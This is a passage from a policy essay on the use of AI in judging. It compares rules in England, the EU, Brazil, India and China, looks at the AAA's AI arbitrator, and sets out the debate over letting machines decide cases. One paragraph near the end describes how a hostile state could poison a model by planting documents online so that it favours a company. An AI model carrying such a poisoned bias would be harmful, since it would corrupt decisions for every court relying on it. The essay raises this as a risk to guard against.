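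The position statement of 9 October 2026 goes further by barring AI from determining the outcome of a case and from displacing judicial reasoning, the assessment of evidence or the exercise of discretion, Scottish Legal News reports. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and remains fully accountable, according to *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026). Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep their data in the UK and have no access to the web. A steering group chaired by the lead judge for AI examines each new product or use before it can go ahead.

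Neither document is legislation. The Constitutional Reform Act 2005 makes the Lady Chief Justice responsible for the training and guidance of judges, and the senior judiciary can rewrite them without asking Parliament. Birss issued the position statement as lead judge for AI, shortly before he became Master of the Rolls. The statement is worded broadly, but according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, its formal audience is senior judges who work with HMCTS and the Ministry of Justice on adopting AI. The 2025 guidance covers what individual judges do.

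A judge who broke these rules might face a complaint, but the breach would not automatically make the ruling invalid. The losing party would first have to find out that the judge had used AI, and then show that the hearing was unfair or the decision wrong. Vos thinks it possible, "even perhaps likely", that some judges will be tempted to use language models in ways the guidance does not allow.

The judiciary and Sumption agree on the central point. Sumption thinks impression and moral response matter in the tasks the statement protects, above all assessing evidence and exercising discretion. But the rules differ from his article in three ways.

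Sumption wants courts to be open about "any use" of AI. The 2025 guidance imposes no general duty to disclose it, and the position statement includes transparency only as a general aim.

The guidance tells judges to check for factual errors and bias, but not for the loss of nuance and context that worries Sumption.

The judiciary has not adopted Lord Sumption's view that AI should never replace human judges. It will keep its approach under review as the technology develops. It justifies the present rules by the integrity of justice and public confidence, and does not claim that a machine could never do the job. The statement also leaves some room for AI to suggest a result. A judge who reads a recommendation, works through the evidence and then agrees has arguably not let AI displace her reasoning. A rule against asking for a recommendation would be easier to enforce, especially if the approved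 tools were set up not to give one.

### What have other countries chosen?

No major system examined here openly allows AI to decide court cases alone. They differ more over how far AI may advise the judge.

| Place | May AI advise on the outcome? | May AI decide? | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Probably, if the judge still does the reasoning | No | Judicial guidance and policy |
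| European Union | Yes, as a high-risk system | No, according to the Act's preamble | EU regulation |
| Brazil | Yes, as support for the judge | Not without the judge's review | Resolution of the National Council of Justice |
| India | Yes, but it may not predict outcomes or score risk | No | Draft regulations |
| China | Yes, for reference | No | Policy of the Supreme People's Court |

The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if a court uses it to research or interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a particular case. A tool that only anonymises judgments or handles office work is generally not high-risk. Vos notes that the Act does not ban machines from advising judges. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to ignore or reverse its output, and must know about the danger of relying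 on it too much (automation bias).

Those duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the EU has moved to postpone them until 2 December 2027. Under the Act's preamble, the final decision must stay with a human, but a preamble guides the interpretation of a law and does not create a separate ban. A court could comply with Article 14 by buying a tool that judges can easily override, even if they rarely do so. However, the EU has kept the old Article 22 that Britain replaced, so people in the EU have a stronger starting position against decisions made by computer alone.

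Brazil has a stronger practical reason to use AI. Its courts have a backlog of about 80 million cases, and Briggs cites a study that found its judges issue an average of nine decisions per working day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves about 53 minutes for each decision, including the reading and any hearing. Resolution 615, which the National Council of Justice adopted in March 2025, treats language models as support for the judge and forbids using them to make decisions without the judge's review.

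Judges who want to use AI must take training. The resolution states a strong preference for tools that the courts provide. A judge may use a private subscription instead, generally without confidential documents, but then takes full personal responsibility for the decision and the information in it. According to Briggs, judges have no equivalent liability when they use the approved tools. That gives them a good reason to choose those tools, but perhaps less reason to check them. English judges are fully responsible whichever tool they use.

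Brazil also requires the court's internal system to record each use of AI automatically, but lets the judge choose whether to mention it in the written decision. The records could help administrators notice that one judge asks for a complete draft in every case. But they don't help a litigant who never learns that they exist, so Sumption would probably find this arrangement inadequate. Requiring both automatic records and disclosure would be better than requiring either alone, because the records would show whether the disclosures were honest.

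India has proposed the most detailed prohibitions. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026) would forbid any judgment, order or finding of fact or law reached by AI alone. AI could advise on a verdict or sentence, but the judge would have to evaluate that advice independently. No authority could relax these bans.

The draft would also ban AI risk scores for every purpose, including bail and the credibility of witnesses. This goes beyond the English rules, and it would make the bail model that outperformed New York's judges unlawful in an Indian court. India's drafters have in effect decided that nobody should lose their liberty because of a machine's prediction, even where the machine predicts better than the judge and would free more people.

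Some of the draft's provisions are hard to reconcile. One bars courts from using AI to predict the outcome of a dispute, but another allows AI to advise on sentencing. Recommending 14 months for the addict is very close to predicting his sentence. The draft makes human review compulsory, but it also lets an official skip the check on an AI output if they record their reasons in writing. Despite its prohibitions, the draft contains a presumption in favour of adopting AI responsibly and a principle called "Innovation over Restraint".

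These rules were still a draft in late November 2026, according to the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026). The Supreme Court of India had extended its consultation on them until 15 July. Once the final version is published, the chief justice of each High Court will decide when it takes effect in the lower courts, so the same AI tool could be lawful in one state and banned in another.

China has gone furthest in practice. Its "smart courts" use software to find similar cases and, in some places, to draft judgments (Ferrari, 2026). Vos says the Chinese model keeps a human in the loop in criminal sentencing. But the software can still put pressure on the judge. Some Chinese courts have used software that warns when a proposed sentence departs from those in similar cases, and a judge who has to explain the difference to a superior may find it easier to change the sentence.

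Chinese courts use software to draft judgments, but China's written rule is the closest of all to Sumption's position. In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion that bars AI from replacing judges in deciding cases, however far the technology develops. Judges may use AI output only as a reference, and they remain responsible for their decisions.

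## Should a machine be allowed to decide any cases?

A van knocks a woman off her bicycle and breaks her wrist. The driver's insurer admits fault, both sides accept the medical report, and they disagree only about whether the injury is worth £9,000 or £14,000. In an October 2025 speech published by the Judiciary of England and Wales, Vos said that AI could assess damages like hers from earlier cases in a couple of minutes, while she might wait two years for a judge to do it. He said nobody could really tell him why AI shouldn't decide such cases.

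Sumption would make her wait for the judge, as the current rules require. But Parliament and the judiciary can change the rules, and several judges and scholars would let a machine decide at least some cases. They disagree about which cases and who should choose them.

Le Club des Juristes, a French legal think tank, has recommended that France consider using algorithms, including AI, in compensation claims like the cyclist's. Vos welcomes its report, which treats the calculation as largely mechanical once a machine has every relevant recent case. But this has proved difficult in France, where the government authorised DataJust, an algorithm meant to learn typical awards from court decisions, in 2020 and abandoned it two years later. The cyclist's claim is mechanical only because the two sides agree on the facts. If the insurer said that she had broken her wrist before the crash, somebody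 would have to decide whether to believe her.

### Machine decisions by agreement

eBay decides 60 million disputes a year between buyers and sellers, each within 24 hours, and Vos says that 90% of them end without any human involvement. The figure is older than today's language models. An official advisory group led by Richard Susskind, a scholar of law and technology, quoted it in 2015. Many of these disputes need little intelligence of any kind. If a buyer says that a kettle never arrived, software can look up the courier's tracking record and refund her.

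eBay also has advantages that a court lacks. It can often recover the money from the seller without sending bailiffs, and a seller who thinks the result is wrong can still sue. Its success is good evidence that people will put up with automated decisions about kettles when they can still go to court afterwards.

In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that runs private alternatives to court, launched an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that need no witnesses (*AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The association trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards, and Mayer Brown (2025) calls it the first AI tool that a major arbitral institution has used to generate awards.

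The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) set out the steps. Suppose a roofer says a homeowner owes him $18,000. He pays $2,500 to file the claim and gets it back if she refuses to use the system. If she agrees, each side uploads its arguments and evidence, and the AI summarises them. Both sides can comment on the summaries. The AI also picks the human arbitrator who will check its work, though either side can object to the choice, for example because of bias. The AI then drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it before signing.

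Without extensions or a counterclaim, the deadlines add up to nine weeks plus the time for comments. Eight of those weeks are for the two sides to respond and write their submissions, so a faster machine could not shorten the process much.

Letting the parties check the summaries is a good safeguard, because the homeowner can point out that the AI has missed her complaint about a leak. But according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the parties never see the AI's analysis of the key issues or its draft award. If the homeowner loses, she cannot tell whether the arbitrator thought the case through or just signed the AI's draft.

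The association says on its website that a human always decides. LawNext's *AAA Readies November Launch of AI-Powered Arbitrator for Construction Disputes* (2025) quotes the association's technology chief, Didia, giving a different impression: "The AI is issuing an award, but the human is validating it." Counting how often arbitrators change the outcome would be the best way to find out which description is more accurate. The association already monitors their corrections, so it could publish that number.

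The system had only one case on its docket in early 2026, according to *The surprising case for AI judges*, the introduction to a podcast interview with the association's president, Bridget McCormack. The association now reports that cases finish 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less. McCormack had predicted savings of 25–30% in time and 30–50% in cost. The association's website does not give the number of cases behind these early results, so it is hard to know how reliable they are.

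The association aims for the AI to match a human arbitrator's decision in 75–85% of cases, according to *AI Arbitrator Is Paving the Way for the Future of Dispute Resolution*, a guide by the law firm Hinckley Allen. At 80%, one draft in five would differ from the human's decision. Some of those differences would not be errors, since two human arbitrators would sometimes disagree too, and the target means little until someone measures how often that happens.

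The law firm Hinckley Allen's guide put the value limit at $25,000, which the association planned to raise. By August, Vos was unsure whether the limit was $25,000 or $50,000. The system now also takes commercial disputes. No court had tested one of its awards when the guide was written. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision has set aside another arbitrator's award for relying too much on AI.

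### If both sides agree

Vos sees no reason in principle to stop competent businesses from choosing a system like this. He would also allow machine-made decisions in court, but only with the parties' fully informed consent and after Parliament has changed the law. His reason is that a court is a person's last resort. In Edinburgh, he said the government may use AI to set somebody's pension because they can challenge the result before a judge. If a machine also made the final judicial decision, they would have no human left to review it.

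This rule is attractive because the cyclist could have her money this month, and anyone who wanted a judge could still have one. It also addresses much of Sumption's worry about acceptance, because someone who chose the machine has less reason to resent a decision against them.

But her choice may not be very free. Suppose she can't work because of a broken wrist and has run up £10,000 of debt at 20% interest. In two years she will owe £14,400. She is therefore better off taking £10,000 from a machine today than £13,000 from a judge in two years, even if she is sure the judge's figure would be right. The insurer can wait as long as it likes.

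In fairness to Vos, claimants already settle for too little under the same pressure, and a machine might well award more than the insurer offers. The bigger problem is that the insurer knows this too. If both sides must agree to let a machine decide, the side that gains from delay can refuse. Requiring consent may therefore make the option least useful to the people who most need a quick decision.

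Widespread consent can also make it harder to choose a human judge, and consent means little without that choice. If most claimants accept the machine, ministers can hire fewer judges, the wait for a judge gets longer, and still more claimants accept the machine. Parliament could break this cycle by treating consent as valid only where the court had offered a human hearing within, say, six months and at no extra cost. Vos himself expects agreement to become automatic, which does not sound like fully informed consent.

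Some people may agree to AI arbitration before any dispute exists. Hinckley Allen warns that contractors who sign take-it-or-leave-it contracts could be bound to it. American companies already put arbitration clauses in contracts for phones and smart washing machines. English law gives consumers some protection by treating an arbitration clause as unfair to them if the claim is for £5,000 or less. A stricter rule would count only consent given after the dispute has begun.

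Consent is weakest as a justification for machine decisions when they affect somebody who has no say. Two parents could agree, without their daughter's consent, to let a machine decide where she lives. Vos has asked whether criminals should be able to choose a machine to sentence them. They would presumably choose the machine or the judge, whichever was more lenient, and their victims would have no say.

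Future litigants have no say either. In his 2025 speech, Vos worried that AI decisions would reflect knowledge at one moment and would not develop human thought. In 2012, for example, the Court of Appeal decided to raise damages for pain and suffering by 10%. A machine that had learned from earlier awards would have kept awarding the old rate. If nearly everybody with a broken wrist chose the machine, judges would see too few of these cases to notice that the awards had become unfair.

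### If the stakes are small

Briggs pays more attention to what people stand to lose. He guesses that the average taxpayer would let a robot settle a quarrel over a second-hand kettle, but would want a human when a case threatens somebody's liberty, home, access to their children or financial survival. *High Court Judge Says AI Could Be Used In Simple Cases* (Janes, 2026) reports that Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, a High Court judge, has said there is "definitely scope" for AI to decide simple cases such as traffic and parking disputes.

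Courts already give more time to more serious cases. A murder gets a jury and weeks of evidence, while a £300 debt might get an hour with a district judge. That hour can easily cost more than a parking ticket is worth. A threshold would also stop parties from choosing delay, because a company that owed a builder £300 could not insist on waiting for a judge.

The Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 already provides for defendants who plead guilty online to certain minor offences to accept an automatic conviction and a fixed penalty, without a magistrate looking at the case. Ministers had offences such as fare dodging in mind. The procedure needs no AI, because the defendant has admitted the offence and the penalty is fixed.

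Contested cases are harder to sort by size. A speeding conviction usually adds at least three points to a driver's licence, which is a nuisance if she has none. A carer who already has nine would normally be banned for at least six months and might lose her job. The court can let her keep driving if a ban would cause exceptional hardship, and Sumption wants humans to keep making that kind of judgement. A machine for "traffic cases" would have to identify cases like hers and pass them to a magistrate.

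Hinckley Allen also points out that an AI arbitrator's findings in a small case may bind the same parties in a later dispute over more money. If the AI finds in a $10,000 claim that a builder laid the foundations badly, the builder may not be able to deny it when the owner sues him for $500,000.

Any threshold below which a machine could decide cases would probably rise. The limit for small claims in England and Wales was £1,000 in 1995 and has been £10,000 since 2013. The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator took about a year to expand from construction into commercial disputes. The association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* answers "Not yet" to the question of whether it suits complex or subjective cases.

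Raising the threshold can be reasonable. If a machine handles parking tickets well for five years, that is a good reason to try it on small debts. The danger is that the threshold will change, or stay the same, without anybody deciding that it should. Briggs recalls a hastily written "pilot" rule for filing court documents online that stayed in force, mistakes included, for almost ten years. Parliament could make any threshold for AI decisions expire after a few years unless MPs voted to renew it.

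### If the public chooses

Briggs thinks the public should set the threshold, not judges. He calls this a "democratic question", especially for taxpayers, who would have to pay for human judges when a machine might do the work more cheaply. Judges also have an interest in the answer because machines could take over their work, so their claim that only humans can judge can sound self-interested. Vos warns that lawyers and judges will lose public confidence if they look protectionist.

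Sumption retired in 2018 and has no job to protect, but he may still find Briggs's argument hard to resist because he has long argued that judges should leave more decisions to politics. If Parliament voted to let machines decide parking disputes, he could call the law foolish, but he would have trouble calling it illegitimate. His claim that AI should never replace judges would then be advice that voters could reject.

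But most voters know little about courts, and Vos notes that people take very little interest in them until they have a legal problem of their own. Someone who has never been in court might be glad to save money on other people's hearings. Many of the people who need those hearings, such as prisoners and asylum seekers, are unpopular. A majority could send their cases to a machine while keeping judges for itself, even though a fair hearing is partly meant to protect people from the majority. Article 6 offers some protection against this.

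Voters would also be unlikely to get a direct say. They choose a government on many issues at once, and a minister might then settle this one through regulations and contracts that few people read. Briggs served on several of the groups that supervised the last wave of court technology, and he says they worked "behind closed doors". He thinks human judges are "mainly irreplaceable", but he accepts that the public has to be convinced. He wants judges to explain publicly which human qualities the courts need and persuade people to pay for them.

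### If the results are better

Susskind cares more about what works than about who chooses. Rose (2026), in *Susskind*, quotes a chapter that Susskind added to the 30th anniversary edition of his book *The Future of Law*. Lawyers often ask him how a machine could exercise judgement. He replies that judgement is the process humans use to manage uncertainty, and that asking whether AI has it is like asking whether submarines can swim. He thinks it matters only whether machines can handle uncertainty, and because they "manifestly and absolutely" can, he concludes that "the judgement objection falls away".

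This addresses the core of Sumption's argument about impression and moral response. Susskind could accept it as a description of human judges and still deny that a machine has to work the same way. The cyclist wants the right figure soon and has little reason to care what the judge felt while working it out.

He expects AI systems to be reliable for most practical purposes by the early 2030s, and most of them to need no human supervision. Supervision would then be more likely to make the results worse. Law students who reviewed default judgments in Los Angeles added only about one percentage point to the accuracy of the tool they were checking.

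Susskind's argument is strongest where somebody can check the results. If a judge or a machine sends a girl to live with her father, nobody finds out how she would have done with her mother. In such cases, "better results" would mean results that more people agreed with, or that resembled judges' earlier decisions.

Susskind also makes an exception that weakens his case. He suggests that criminal law might be different, because society may regard human involvement as "intrinsically important". If a human should send someone to prison even when a machine would choose the same sentence, it is hard to see why a human shouldn't also decide whether to take away someone's child. Yet Susskind expects even family law to change, with the help of systems that detect and express emotion. Perhaps he thinks the public will feel differently about the two, but then he is relying on public opinion and not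 on results.

### Who controls the machine?

Lord Reed and Dame Victoria Sharp are closer to Sumption, but some of their reasons would still apply if AI became wiser than any judge. At the event where he asked students about losing a dispute over a child, Reed also said that AI is hard to regulate because a small number of companies in one country own it. Botsford reports that the panel discussed how easily a hostile state could "poison" AI. For example, an attacker might plant thousands of documents online so that a model trained on them would favour a certain company whenever its name came up. Poisoning a model could do more damage than bribing a judge because it could affect every court that uses the model.

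Sharp worries about "system capture", in which courts come to depend on a few private systems whose owners update them without anyone noticing. She expects this to happen gradually, starting with standard prompts and summaries and ending with standard decisions. A model the government buys may also reflect the government's priorities without anybody acting improperly. If ministers want shorter queues, for example, they may choose a system that labels many cases "low complexity" and sends them for a decision on paper. The tenant with the broken boiler might not get a hearing because of a label no judge chose. Rozenberg notes that Sharp was about to retire when she said this, so she could hardly be accused of protecting her job.

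Her lecture also offers some hope that institutions can solve such problems. In 1289 Edward I ordered an inquiry into judicial corruption that led to the removal of judges. Judges later had to swear not to take gifts from the parties, and in 1701 the Act of Settlement gave them security of tenure. Parliament could protect a model in similar ways, and could also require that it be publicly owned. But nobody knows yet how well these measures would protect against poisoning, since whoever approves the updates may not know what to look for.

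These arguments don't support Sumption's distinction between AI that assists judges and AI that replaces them. A hostile state that could poison an AI judge could also poison the tool that summarises evidence for a human judge, and the judge might never notice. Anyone who finds Reed and Sharp convincing should also worry about AI-assisted decisions, which Sumption allows. Sharp does worry about them, although she thinks it would be "irresponsible" for the courts not to use AI. On the other hand, two companies that choose an AI arbitrator for a dispute about concrete do little harm to judicial independence.

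### The people who are waiting

Delay hurts others besides the cyclist. Suppose a father has not seen his ten-year-old daughter since his former wife stopped his visits, and he faces a year's wait for a final hearing. The table shows what each position seems to offer the two of them.

| Position | The cyclist | The father |
|---|---|---|
| Sumption | A judge, however long it takes | A judge, however long it takes |
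| Vos | A machine, if the insurer also agrees | A judge, unless both parents choose a machine |
| Briggs | Whichever the public will accept and pay for | Probably a judge, because the case concerns a child |
| Susskind | A machine, once it is reliable | Perhaps a machine that can respond to emotion |
| Reed | A judge, unless strong checks protect public trust | A judge |
| Sharp | A judge, with more public money to shorten the wait | A judge, with more public money to shorten the wait |

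Smith's suggestion doesn't directly help either of them, though a judge who didn't have to hear parking disputes might reach them sooner. Reed's concern about trust could support either side, because people also lose trust in a court that keeps them waiting for years.

Sharp gives the most direct reply to the argument from delay. She fears that governments will offer AI "as a substitute for the public investment justice requires". In 2019–20 the Ministry of Justice's funding for the courts agency was 21% lower in real terms than in 2010–11. The state chose to spend less, so it cannot fairly present the machine as the only alternative to a two-year wait. This is a good answer to a minister, but it does little for the cyclist, who will not get a judge by next month however she votes. The money may never come if Briggs is right about taxpayers.

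A rough calculation shows how strong the argument from delay can be. Suppose a court receives 1,000 damages claims like the cyclist's, and its judges can decide 400 of them this year and get 97% right. They would make 388 right decisions and 12 wrong ones, and 600 people would still be waiting. A machine that decided all 1,000 and got 93% right would make 930 right decisions and 70 wrong ones. It would have a higher error rate than the judges, but more than twice as many people would get the right decision this year.

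The 70 people who got wrong decisions could reasonably object to a system that accepts those errors so that everyone else gets a faster decision. But the judges still have time for 400 cases, so if 200 of the 1,000 people asked a judge to review their case, the court could hear all of them within the year.

Britain's construction industry already uses a human version of this arrangement. Since 1998 either side in most construction contracts has been able to take a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally has to decide within 28 days. The loser pays immediately but can still go to court, where a judge considers the dispute afresh. A machine could make the same kind of temporary decision about the cyclist's wrist. The insurer could not block it by refusing to agree, and nobody would lose the right to a judge.

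AI would still be making the decision, so Sumption would presumably object. But if the machine awards the cyclist £3,000 too much, a judge can order her to pay it back, although she may have spent it. Mistakes about homes and children are much harder to undo. If a machine wrongly orders a tenant's eviction in March, a judge who rules for her in October can't give her the flat back once another family has moved in.
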